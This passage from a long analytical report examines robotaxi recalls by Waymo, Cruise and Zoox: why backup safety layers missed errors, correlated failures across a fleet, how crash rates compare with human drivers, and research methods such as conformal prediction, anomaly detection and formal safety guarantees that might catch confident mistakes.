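| Waymo, school buses | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | Yes (stated) | No (stated) |
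| Zoox, lane crossings | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | Yes (inferred) | Partly (stated) |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | Yes (inferred) | Partly (inferred) |
| Waymo, police hand signals | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | Partly (stated) | No (stated) |

Sixteen of the eighteen "stated" answers are in the last two columns. Those columns mostly cover what a bystander could have seen, such as whether the car hit something or was already stopped. The companies have disclosed far less about what happened inside the car.

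### Nothing for the diagnostics to find

A lack of alarms probably helps explain why the fallback layers did not stop the errors in eleven of the thirteen rows, although no company has confirmed this for any of them. The Part 573 form has a field for "any warning that can occur", such as a grinding noise or a dashboard light in an ordinary recall. Waymo left it blank or entered "NR" in all six recall reports it filed before November 2026. Zoox entered "N/A" in the report that NHTSA published on the fallen rider.

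The school bus recall offers better evidence than an empty field, which does not prove that the car raised no alarm. Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions were fully functional as its cars passed the buses, so a diagnostic that looks for broken sensors would have found none.

An alarm also helps only if the response to it is right. Cruise's collision detection subsystem registered the impact with the pedestrian in October 2023, but it responded by pulling the car over. On East Oltorf Street in Austin, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a question about it, and an employee gave the wrong answer. None of the four explanations covers the Austin case, because the fallback started when it should have and the error came from the fallback itself.

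### Two safeguards with one weakness

It is harder to confirm that the fallback layers shared the main system's mistaken picture of the situation. This explanation fits only two of the thirteen rows. Whether it fits the other eleven is unknown because the companies did not explain what their fallback layers detected.

In the Cruise crash, the subsystem that chose the response located the impact from the position the main software had tracked. That position was wrong, so the subsystem chose the wrong response.

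The evidence is less direct for Waymo's collision with the pole. One of the four conditions Waymo gave NHTSA was that the pole had no other objects near it that the car "would react to and avoid". This implies that nothing in the driving system would react to the pole itself. A separate collision check may have used the same low damage score, made a similar mistake on its own, or not covered slow maneuvers like this one.

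Koopman suspected that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the error mattered only because the car was pulling over. In *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), he asked how the low score got through peer review, simulation and road testing. These are also safeguards, and they may all have missed the error because curbs usually keep cars away from poles.

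The car was pulling over to pick up a passenger, but robotaxis also pull over when something breaks. A Waymo with a failing sensor could have chosen the same spot in the alley and hit the same pole, because its fallback would have used the same map and damage score.

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much such common causes matter. Suppose two safeguards each have a probability p of failing when the car needs them. Beta (β) is the share of those failures whose cause also disables the other safeguard. Then:

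P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause. The second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| β | Meaning | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The safeguards are independent | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 1% of failures have a shared cause | About 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1 | 10% have a shared cause | About 1 in 100,000 |
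| 0.5 | Half have a shared cause | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 | The second safeguard adds nothing | 1 in 10,000 |

The recall reports give no estimate of p or β, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly a shared weakness cancels the benefit of a second safeguard. With β at 0.1, both safeguards fail together about 1,000 times as often as independent safeguards would, and almost all of those double failures come from the shared cause.

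The model also shows why making each safeguard more reliable may achieve less than expected. With β at 0.1, halving p only halves the chance of a double failure, whereas it would cut that chance to a quarter if the safeguards were independent. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes a double failure about ten times less likely, even if p stays the same.

Engineers mostly apply the model to duplicated hardware, where a shared cause might be heat or a bad batch of parts. Errors in driving software, by contrast, concentrate in particular scenes. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is hard, and two safeguards each fail in 10% of hard scenes and never in easy ones. Each then fails once in 10,000 scenes overall. Even if they fail independently of each other within the hard scenes, both fail in 1% of those scenes, or once in 100,000 scenes overall. That is about the rate the model gives with β at 0.1, although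 the safeguards share no code, sensors or data.

Two separately built systems can therefore fail together just because the same cases are difficult for both. A thin chain returns few laser pulses to any lidar, and a pickup towed backwards at an angle is rare in any company's training data. Zoox's collision checker has its own perception software, which should reduce β but is unlikely to bring it to zero.

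In two of the collisions, a safeguard may have assessed the situation correctly but acted too late. Cruise's car braked before it hit the bus, and Zoox's braked hard before it hit the car in Las Vegas. Neither company said whether the main software or a separate check commanded the braking. Late braking still reduced the damage, so a fallback layer could have partly succeeded in a crash that this report counts as a failure.

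### One release in thousands of cars

The same reasoning applies to a fleet of cars with the same software, such as the two Waymos that hit the towed pickup.

Suppose 20 robotaxis pass an unusual object in one morning, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misjudging an object of this kind. If their errors are independent, at least one car makes the mistake on about one such morning in 500, and two cars make it on only about one in 500,000. If the cars instead all respond identically, all 20 misjudge the object on about one morning in 10,000, and none do on the others.

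The average number of errors is the same in both fleets, so a crash rate per million miles would not distinguish them. But in one fleet, 20 cars might drive into a road crew's closed lane instead of one. Real fleets fall between the two because cars approach from different angles and at different speeds, but the clusters of freeway entries suggest that the errors can be strongly linked.

Fallback layers inside the car do little to stop an error from repeating across a fleet, because every car has the same layers. If a second check accepts the wrong path in one car, it will probably accept it in the others.

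### A clear path through a closed lane

In four rows, a safeguard that checked only for collisions would have had little reason to intervene. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus with 2 meters to spare and no child is visible, a collision checker will find the path clear. The same is true of an empty freeway lane behind a row of cones, as long as the car fits between the cones.

Waymo gave this explanation almost explicitly in its school bus report, where it cited the working sensors as a reason the risk was limited. Those sensors protected against a collision but did not make the car wait.

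Floodwater poses a related problem because a collision check usually has to ignore water on the road, or the car would stop for every puddle. This explanation only partly fits smoke, because the danger may be a solid object behind it. In the hand signal case, the car broke a rule, and a collision followed.

It is less clear why Waymo's validation layer did not help, since it should check paths against traffic laws too. The recalled cars may not have had the layer in that form, or it may have lacked the relevant rule. Or it may have had the rule but incorrect information. A rule against entering closed lanes works only if the software recognizes that the lane is closed. If the layer gets that information from the main software, its rule check fails for the same reason as the planner.

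### Stopping was usually possible

The lack of a simple safe stop explains the least. In nine of the thirteen errors in the table, the car could probably have avoided the error by braking earlier or staying where it was. The Waymo that hit the pole was moving slowly through an alley, and the one behind the towed pickup could have slowed down and followed it.

In four of those nine cases, the car had stopped or was stopping when the critical error occurred. The software then moved the car with a pedestrian underneath, beside a fallen rider, past a school bus or against an officer's signal. A minimal-risk maneuver would have left these cars where they already were.

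The explanation fits better where stopping is itself dangerous. Zoox attributed some of its lane crossings to attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. On a freeway, a car whose software can't reliably identify the lane ahead cannot simply stop among vehicles traveling at 65 mph. In Zoox's driveway error, a car traveling above 40 mph could also detect its mistake too late to stop in time. Waymo did not say whether the speed of the road made its software less likely to stop for the flood.

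### What the companies leave out

Waymo gave no cause in any of the six reports it filed before November 2026. The defect descriptions partly explain what went wrong, but they concern the main driving software. None of the six reports mentions a backup computer, a separate collision-avoidance system or the validation layer.

When companies do mention a fallback, they rarely explain what it did. Zoox described its impact detector but did not say whether it registered the scooter. Waymo's construction zone report to NHTSA listed "more Remote Assistance capability" as part of the repair. This suggests that remote staff could previously do little for a car in a closed lane, but Waymo did not say whether any of the 13 cars had contacted them. The flood report to NHTSA mentions operating limits only as the interim remedy and does not explain why the existing limits had let the car reach the water.

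The reports also do not show whether a faulty part was a learned module. This matters for the fallback layers because two neural networks trained on the same data could share a weakness that a hand-written check would not have.

Crash reports give another reason not to infer much from what a company leaves out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the written accounts in the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The model rated 20 of 112 crashes with a deployed airbag as too minor for a police report, because the accounts never mentioned the airbag. A separate field on the form recorded the deployment. In 26 crashes, the contact points indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the text.

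Those were crash reports, and some of the errors may have been the model's own. But the same companies write the recall reports, which have no separate field for whether a fallback intervened. If a report does not mention a fallback, there may have been none, or it may have failed, acted too late or never started.

### The failures that never reached the road

A more serious objection to this comparison is that recalls record only the errors that the fallback layers did not stop. If a robotaxi wrongly predicts that another car will turn, and its collision checker rejects the resulting path, the robotaxi brakes, the trip continues, and nobody files a recall.

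Suppose one company's software makes 1,000 dangerous errors in a year and its fallback layers stop 990, while another's makes 20 and its layers stop 10. The first company's layers stop 99% of the errors and the second's stop 50%, but ten errors reach the road in each case, and the two companies might file identical recalls. Nobody could detect this difference by analyzing only the ten recalled errors.

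The objection is correct, and it rules out any estimate of how often fallback layers work. For the same reason, the table cannot show which explanation is most common among all errors. For example, layers that check for collisions may stop most wrong predictions, which would make rule-breaking a larger share of the remaining errors than of all errors.

None of the sixteen recalls describes a failed sensor or computer that its backup did not cover. Parts must have failed many times over hundreds of millions of miles, so the backup hardware has probably worked well. Backups may also have failed in cases that companies described elsewhere, or where the failure did no harm.

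The recalls also leave out some serious events. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, according to Claims Journal, but none of the sixteen recalls concerns that collision.

One documented case in the recalls is still enough to show that a particular kind of error can pass every layer. Measuring how often this happens would require the companies' records of near misses, rejected paths and fallback activations. NHTSA required Zoox to report fallback attempts monthly, but even those reports may leave out paths that the collision checker silently rejects.

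### How often do Waymo's cars crash?

Crash rates avoid part of this problem because they compare all crashes above some threshold with all the miles driven. They measure the combined result of the driving software, the fallback layers and everything else. The studies below are about Waymo because Cruise and Zoox have not published the mileage that outsiders would need to calculate these rates.

Waymo maintains the largest comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every qualifying crash in which another road user or object touched a Waymo, regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human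 injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to police.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that American car insurers fund, published a separate study in July 2026. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The absolute rates cited for this study come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

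| Source | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| IIHS | Reportable to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| IIHS | Any injury | Not given | Not given | 81% lower |

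Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with a count as small as three, chance alone could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Waymo and IIHS used different methods and studied different periods, but reached almost the same result for injury crashes.

Waymo's researchers described an earlier version of their method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo also quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, who said that the consistency of the results across locations supports the conclusions.

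There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver, though the exact size of the advantage is less certain.

### What critics question

The IIHS result depends on a judgment about which crashes a person would have reported. When Jang applied a similar test to reports from the whole industry, about 27% of crashes qualified, compared with about 22% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count of 64 driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to about 61%, which is still large.

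The results also vary by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher, although Waymo had driven too little there for the difference to mean much. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes over different years, but the gap also shows that the choice of benchmark can matter a lot in a dense city. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

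Another criticism is that driverless cars often travel empty and so have fewer people on board to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes comparable to those in police records, 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones caused an injury. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only cars with passengers are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

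This weakens comparisons based on injuries but does not explain Waymo's whole advantage. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment in its own car was 95% below the human benchmark. It also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car is empty.

The benchmark includes old cars and drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is appropriate for estimating how Waymo changes safety on today's roads, but a careful driver in a modern car would be harder to beat. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re and described on Waymo's website, partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

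Most of these studies also depend on data from Waymo. IIHS and Waymo both rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports that Waymo wrote, so an error in either could affect both results. IIHS called for better federal data collection, partly because companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drive. Its president, David Harkey, said the current system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

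Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines individual crashes instead of rates, using reports on 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In one, an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it does not include that crash.

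### Why safer cars can still need recalls

Waymo could have a low crash rate despite all of its recalls. It reported no injuries from the towed pickup, the pole, the gates and chains, the flood, the school buses or the closed freeway lanes, so none of those events would count in its injury rate. The school bus and freeway cases involved no collisions, so they wouldn't count in any crash rate, however often they happened.

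The crash rates also exclude freeways, where two of the recalls arose, because Waymo has driven too few miles there for a statistical comparison. Waymo acknowledges that it also needs more miles to compare fatal crashes, so the rates do not show whether it prevents deaths. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026.

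Waymo recalled its software over a kind of crash that its cars have less often than human drivers do. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes, the category that includes hitting poles. The study probably left out many of the gate collisions because they were too minor or happened on private property.

Waymo's figures show 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind. According to Jang, the driverless car is usually the one hit. That is consistent with inattentive drivers running into carefully driven cars, but abrupt braking by the driverless cars could also contribute. Jang's data show no clear sign that it does, but they cannot rule it out.

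The crash rates also cannot isolate the effect of one fallback layer or one software release. Waymo combines all its driverless miles because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. The release behind the school bus recall was in wide use for about nine weeks, when Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Those weeks account for roughly 7% of the miles in Waymo's comparison. If the release had doubled the rate of injury crashes during that time, Waymo's overall advantage would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

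## Which checks could catch a confident mistake?

Most of the errors behind these recalls probably triggered no alarm, because the wrong forecasts and paths looked normal. A safeguard against such errors has to test whether the output is right, or keep the car safe even if it is wrong. Researchers have developed several methods, and robotaxi companies may already use some of them. The experiments below used public driving data, simulators and a model car instead of the recalled software, so they show what a method can do in principle but not whether it would have prevented a particular crash.

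### Adding a margin to each forecast

An overconfident forecast would do less harm if the planner allowed for how wrong such forecasts tend to be. Conformal prediction works this out from past errors. Suppose developers have 99 recorded forecasts of where a car would be two seconds later. They measure how far off each forecast was and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 2.4 meters, they draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast, and the planner keeps the robotaxi out of the circle. The car's actual position will be inside the circle at least 90% of the time, provided new traffic resembles the recorded traffic. This works with any prediction model because it uses only the model's measured errors.

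*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested the idea on 49,787 trajectories from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. The deliberately crude prediction model took two seconds of data on each road user and projected the same speed and direction for the next six. The researchers randomly split the data 1,000 times, using one part to set the margin and the other to test it. On average, the margins achieved the promised 90% coverage. But some samples produced margins that were too small, and the standard method failed a stricter test, which required at least 90% of the samples to reach the target. Other versions passed by covering more than 90% on average, which normally requires wider margins.

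A target of 90% is also too low for driving. With 30 road users nearby, about three would be outside their circles at any moment. If only 5% of drivers who edge out of a driveway stop again, a 90% margin could miss all of them and still meet its target. A 99% margin calibrated only on driveways would have to include at least four in five of the drivers who stop, so it might have kept Zoox's robotaxi from steering toward the car that stopped in Las Vegas.

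Higher coverage targets need much more data. A 99.99% margin requires at least 9,999 recorded cases, and with exactly that many, the radius is the largest error in the set. The margin also grows as the system predicts further ahead. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), calibration brought coverage close to its 95% target, with regions that were compact for the near future and wider several seconds ahead. A planner that avoids all of a wide region will often brake for a car that would not have entered its path.

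Rare situations are a harder problem. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to control a robot, notes that the guarantee is an average over many trajectories and doesn't hold for each particular scene. If one vehicle in a million is a pickup towed backwards at an angle, the margin can be wrong for every such pickup without noticeably changing the average. Calibrating separately for difficult groups, such as partly hidden vehicles, might have helped with Cruise's bus, but developers first have to identify the group and collect enough examples.

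The guarantee also fails if traffic changes after calibration. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *When Environments Shift* by having the planner observe a condition such as traffic density. A generative model then produces artificial examples for that condition, and the planner adds extra margin in case the examples are unrealistic. In a simulator, this kept the robot safe under several kinds of change, with fewer safety violations than an earlier conformal planner. The planner has to measure the condition, which is easy for traffic density, but nobody had a measurement ready for a tow truck driving straight ahead in a turn lane.

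### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

A robotaxi could drive more carefully if it detected a situation its training had not prepared it for. Many checks for this examine one camera image or laser scan at a time. They might flag thick smoke or a flooded road because the sensor data looks unusual. But Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that planners act on predicted movements, so a check that examines only the scene can miss a bad forecast. The tow truck and pickup in Phoenix were both familiar objects, but they moved together in an unusual way.

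Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor forecasts by comparing them with what happens. If the software predicts that a truck will be 20 meters ahead in two seconds and it is actually 17 meters ahead, the error is 3 meters. One large error doesn't necessarily signal a problem, because forecasts alternate between periods of small and large errors even in normal traffic. In their data, the chance of switching at each step was 15% when cars followed each other on a highway and 91% in areas crowded with pedestrians. The detector therefore compares pairs of consecutive errors with the pattern from normal driving, adds up the differences, and raises an alarm when the total is too high.

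They tested it on three sets of real driving data. To create unfamiliar situations, they shifted the recorded paths by about half a meter on average and at most one meter. Even this small change more than doubled the average forecast error.

The table compares the new detector with the best of the older methods tested. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random altered scene as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows the share of normal scenes the new detector flags when it is sensitive enough to catch 95% of the altered ones.

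| Driving data | New detector's score | Best older method's score | New detector's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.93 | 0.88 | 24% |
| Mixed city traffic | 0.89 | 0.82 | 31% |
| Dense city traffic | 0.84 | 0.77 | 39% |

The new detector is better, but its false alarm rate is far too high for emergency braking. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the highway setting would flag about 2,500 normal scenes for every unfamiliar one it caught. An alarm could still prompt the car to slow down slightly or save a recording for engineers. The test used altered paths in place of real hazards, so the detector might do better or worse on the road.

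The detector also raises alarms late, because nobody can measure a forecast's error until the predicted time has passed. In one comparison, it took an average of 17.5 time steps to raise an alarm. At ten steps a second, a car going 40 mph would travel 31 meters in that time.

The detector might still have helped in Phoenix, because the pickup stayed at an angle and the forecasts could have been wrong for several seconds. Even an alarm that came too late for the first Waymo could have warned the second one, which hit the same pickup minutes later. The detector would have been less useful in Las Vegas, where the other driver's stop was sudden but ordinary. School buses were also familiar, since Waymo's cars encountered thousands of them every week.

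### A detector that does not classify

Waymo's software gave a utility pole a low damage score, and its car drove into the pole. A separate perception channel could prevent this kind of error with a simpler check for anything solid in the way.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a conventional lidar algorithm that detects obstacles without a neural network, and establishes strict limits on what it can detect. The algorithm is certain to detect an object at distance x if the object's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

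If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 meters, the algorithm detects anything at least 40 centimeters tall from 30 meters away, but something 25 centimeters tall, such as a person lying down, only from 15 meters. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 meters per second squared can stop for the taller object from about 41 mph and for the person from about 28 mph. Engineers can use the detection limit to calculate a speed limit before the car drives.

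A design called Perception Simplex uses this algorithm to monitor a car's main software. If the main software misses an obstacle that matters for safety, the monitor stops the car. This could have prevented the pole collision, since the monitor doesn't rely on a damage score that could be wrong. It might also have prevented some of the gate collisions, although a thin chain may not meet the conditions for guaranteed detection. But it would have done little to prevent the collisions with the bus, the pickup or the car in Las Vegas, because the main software had already detected all three.

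The monitor's simplicity is also its main drawback, because it cannot tell a pole from a cardboard box and can respond only by stopping the car. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Synergistic Simplex* that the older design can make a car much too cautious even when the main software is working correctly. In their new version, the monitor first sends the main software the limit that the planned path would break and requests another path. It stops the car only if the new path is also unsafe. With this design, the car in the Phoenix alley might have steered around the pole and found another place to pull over.

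The new version also lets the monitor use lane positions from the main software's neural network. Safety standards normally forbid this, because an error in the network could then affect the monitor. The researchers set out conditions that would make it acceptable, such as requiring that the lane and obstacle detectors do not use each other's output. However, detectors that meet this condition can still use the same sensor data, so fog could mislead both.

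### Planning for everything another driver could do

Developers can make the car's safety independent of the forecast instead of improving the forecast. The planner calculates every position that another road user could physically reach and makes sure the car can avoid them all.

Suppose a car is crossing the road at 5 meters per second, and it can brake at up to 8 meters per second squared or accelerate at up to 3. After one second it will be between 1.6 and 6.5 meters farther on. After two seconds the range is 1.6 to 16 meters, because the car may have stopped early or kept accelerating. The range is the same whether the prediction software gives a 50% or a 99% chance that the car will keep going.

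A planner that avoided the entire range would hardly move in traffic, so *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) has the car always keep a fallback path that is safe whatever other road users do. The car may begin a more optimistic path, such as passing behind the crossing car, only if it will still have a safe fallback after the next step. Otherwise it follows the fallback it already has. At 40 mph, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and hard braking, a robotaxi needs about 28 meters to stop. Under this rule, Zoox's robotaxi in Las Vegas would have had to start slowing at that distance unless it had another safe way out, even if the other driver seemed certain to clear the lane.

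A fallback can keep the car moving instead of stopping it. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions proposed by a large language model, can use either a full stop or a state that remains safe indefinitely. On a highway, the car could follow the vehicle ahead using a cruise controller that researchers have proved correct. That would suit a robotaxi in fast traffic better than stopping in its lane.

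Calculating which states a vehicle could reach can be slow. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, calculate bounds on those states while the vehicle is moving, without the heavy advance computation that a comparable planner needs. Their method reduced safety violations by more than 99% in a racing simulation and drove a model racecar without crashing. These results are weak evidence about city traffic because a racetrack has no pedestrians or driveways.

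In a city, a robotaxi's planner usually has to exclude some physically possible movements by other road users. A pedestrian on a sidewalk could step into the road at any moment, and a robotaxi that planned for this everywhere would crawl along every street. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* therefore limits the possible movements to those that traffic rules allow. The driver who hit a Cruise car in June 2022 was speeding and went straight from a turn lane, so a planner with that limit might have ruled out the movement that caused the crash.

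The October 2023 crash is a more difficult case because few developers would plan for another car throwing a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane. But she had been standing in the next lane, blocked by traffic, and could easily have walked back. A planner that allowed for this would have slowed down instead of accelerating.

### How a safety guarantee works

Some researchers go further and prove mathematically that a car will not cause a collision. A well-known model is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules. The simplest is a formula for the safe distance behind another vehicle:

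d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car takes time t to respond and might accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 8 meters per second (18 mph) and there is a 0.5-second delay before it brakes. It might accelerate at 2 meters per second squared during the delay and then brake at 4, while a bus ahead can brake at 8. The robotaxi would cover 4.25 meters during the delay and reach 9 meters per second. It would need another 10.125 meters to stop, for a total of 14.375 meters. The safe distance is that total minus the bus's stopping distance, which depends on the bus's speed.

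| Speed of the bus | Distance the bus needs to stop | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.25 m | 14.1 m |
| 8 m/s | 4 m | 10.4 m |

Now suppose the bus has slowed to 2 meters per second, but the software estimates its speed at 8. The check then passes a 12-meter gap as safe when it is about 2 meters too short. If the bus brakes fully at that moment and the robotaxi responds exactly as modeled, the robotaxi will hit the bus at about 9 mph. These numbers are invented, but Cruise's software made a similar error when it treated a slowing bus as if it were still moving forward.

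The proof that the formula works goes from one moment to the next, starting with the robotaxi at a safe distance. If the gap becomes too small, the robotaxi has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 meters per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula includes enough room for the delay and the braking. A stopped robotaxi must not set off while the gap is still too small. Every dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the next one begins from a safe distance.

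*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm this result for movement along a lane. The researchers then converted the model into code in a way that preserved the proof. They also derived monitors that measure whether a simulated car's behavior matches the model.

The proof's guarantee applies only if the car measures its surroundings accurately enough and its brakes and reaction time are as good as the model assumes. Other road users must also stay within the assumed limits, for example by not braking harder than B. If all of these conditions hold, the car will not cause a collision, although somebody else may still run into it. The table shows where the recalled errors fall outside the guarantee.

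| Recalled error | What the guarantee would have lacked |
|---|---|
| Cruise, bus | An accurate speed for the bus |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Correct limits on its movement, if the model assumed it would follow the tow truck |
| Zoox, driveway | Nothing, if the check had allowed for the other driver braking |
| Waymo, pole, gates and chains | An accurate list of obstacles |
| Zoox, smoke and fallen rider | An accurate list of obstacles |
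| Cruise, dragged pedestrian | Her correct position, and a limit that allowed for another car throwing her |
| Waymo, flood | Normal grip, and a model that includes water |
| Waymo, police hand signals | The officer's instruction |
| Waymo, school buses and closed lanes | Nothing, because a car can break these rules without a collision |
| Zoox, lane crossings | Nothing, as long as the car kept enough distance from other traffic |
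| Cruise and Zoox, needless braking | Nothing, because the model usually blames the driver behind |

The last row shows how limited the conclusion is. Under RSS, a car that brakes within the assumed limit is not at fault if a motorcyclist hits it from behind, even if it had no reason to brake. NHTSA still treated this kind of braking as a safety problem.

### What caution costs

A check based on RSS could itself cause needless braking, the problem behind the Cruise and Zoox recalls. Suppose a driver moves into the lane 8 meters ahead of the robotaxi while both vehicles are traveling at 8 meters per second. The safe distance under RSS is 10.4 meters, so the robotaxi must brake firmly. Most human drivers would just let the gap grow, so the driver behind may not expect the robotaxi to brake.

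Developers can reduce this by assuming that other drivers brake less sharply. If B is 4 instead of 8, the safe distance in this example falls from 10.4 to 6.4 meters and the robotaxi doesn't have to brake. But the proof no longer applies if the other driver brakes harder than 4. Developers could instead assume that the vehicle ahead might stop instantly. At 25 meters per second (56 mph), this would raise the safe distance from 58 to 97 meters, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

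Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what drivers may reasonably expect of each other. This would at least make the trade-off public. Outsiders do not now know what limits Waymo or Zoox use.

### Checking a path against traffic rules

RSS would not have made Waymo's cars wait for school buses. Its five principles cover hitting someone from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents where possible. The limited visibility principle might make a robotaxi slow down beside a bus, because a child could step out from behind it. But if the robotaxi were slow enough to stop in time, it could drive past without violating RSS. Texas law requires it to wait even if no child is nearby.

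A separate check could apply that law as a written rule and reject any path past a school bus that has flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, unless a divider separates the two directions of traffic. This could have prevented the behavior behind the 2025 recall, because the rule does not depend on whether the car is blocking the bus. Waymo's repair gave waiting a higher priority inside the main software. A separate rule would also still apply if a later release changed that software.

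The rule would still fail if the car missed the flashing lights or accepted a remote employee's wrong answer about them. Rule checks can also depend on forecasts. *SanDRA* uses a wide set of possible movements by other vehicles to prevent collisions, but only their most likely movements to enforce traffic rules such as keeping a safe distance. This makes the car less cautious, but an overconfident forecast can then make the rule check give the wrong result.

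Strict rules also need exceptions. A rule against crossing the center line would have prevented some of Zoox's 62 lane crossings, but it would also leave a robotaxi stuck behind delivery vans parked in its lane. If the rule makes an exception for double-parked vehicles, the software can wrongly apply it by mislabeling a car waiting at a red light as double-parked.

Developers do not necessarily write all these rules by hand. Waymo says its validation layer uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This may help the layer handle exceptions, but it also makes the layer harder to verify than a short written rule.

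Waymo also uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to help with scenes such as a police officer directing traffic. Waymo says these models are too slow for real-time control, but a stationary car has more time. In four of the recalled errors, the car was stopped or stopping before it made the critical mistake, so even a two-second check could have helped before the car moved off. The check would add a short delay at each such stop, and the slower model could also be wrong.

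### Testing each release for lost behavior

New software can also lose an ability the old version had, as Cruise's did with articulated buses and Waymo's did with school buses. In both cases, running the old and new versions through the same scenes might have revealed the change before release.

Driving more miles is too slow a check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that it would take 30 million miles to gather evidence that a car matches the fatality rate of human drivers, and 30 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer. Even a small change to the planning software could create a new fault, so the count would have to start again after each change. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in fall 2025, 30 million miles would take 15 weeks, but the two Cruise releases covered by the bus recall are dated only four weeks apart.

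Companies therefore rely heavily on simulation. Replaying a recorded scene is not enough, because the other vehicles do not respond to the robotaxi. Waymo uses simulations in which they do respond. It also uses an AI system called the Critic to look for bad driving, including traffic violations, in simulation and on the road. In principle, the Critic could flag a car that starts moving too early beside a school bus.

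Developers also need enough test scenes to catch rare errors. If a new release illegally passes a stopped school bus once in every 1,000 encounters, they need about 3,000 independent scenes to have a 95% chance of finding the error. If it does so once in every 20, they need about 60. The scenes also have to vary in bus design, lighting and traffic, because running the same scene 3,000 times is little better than running it once.

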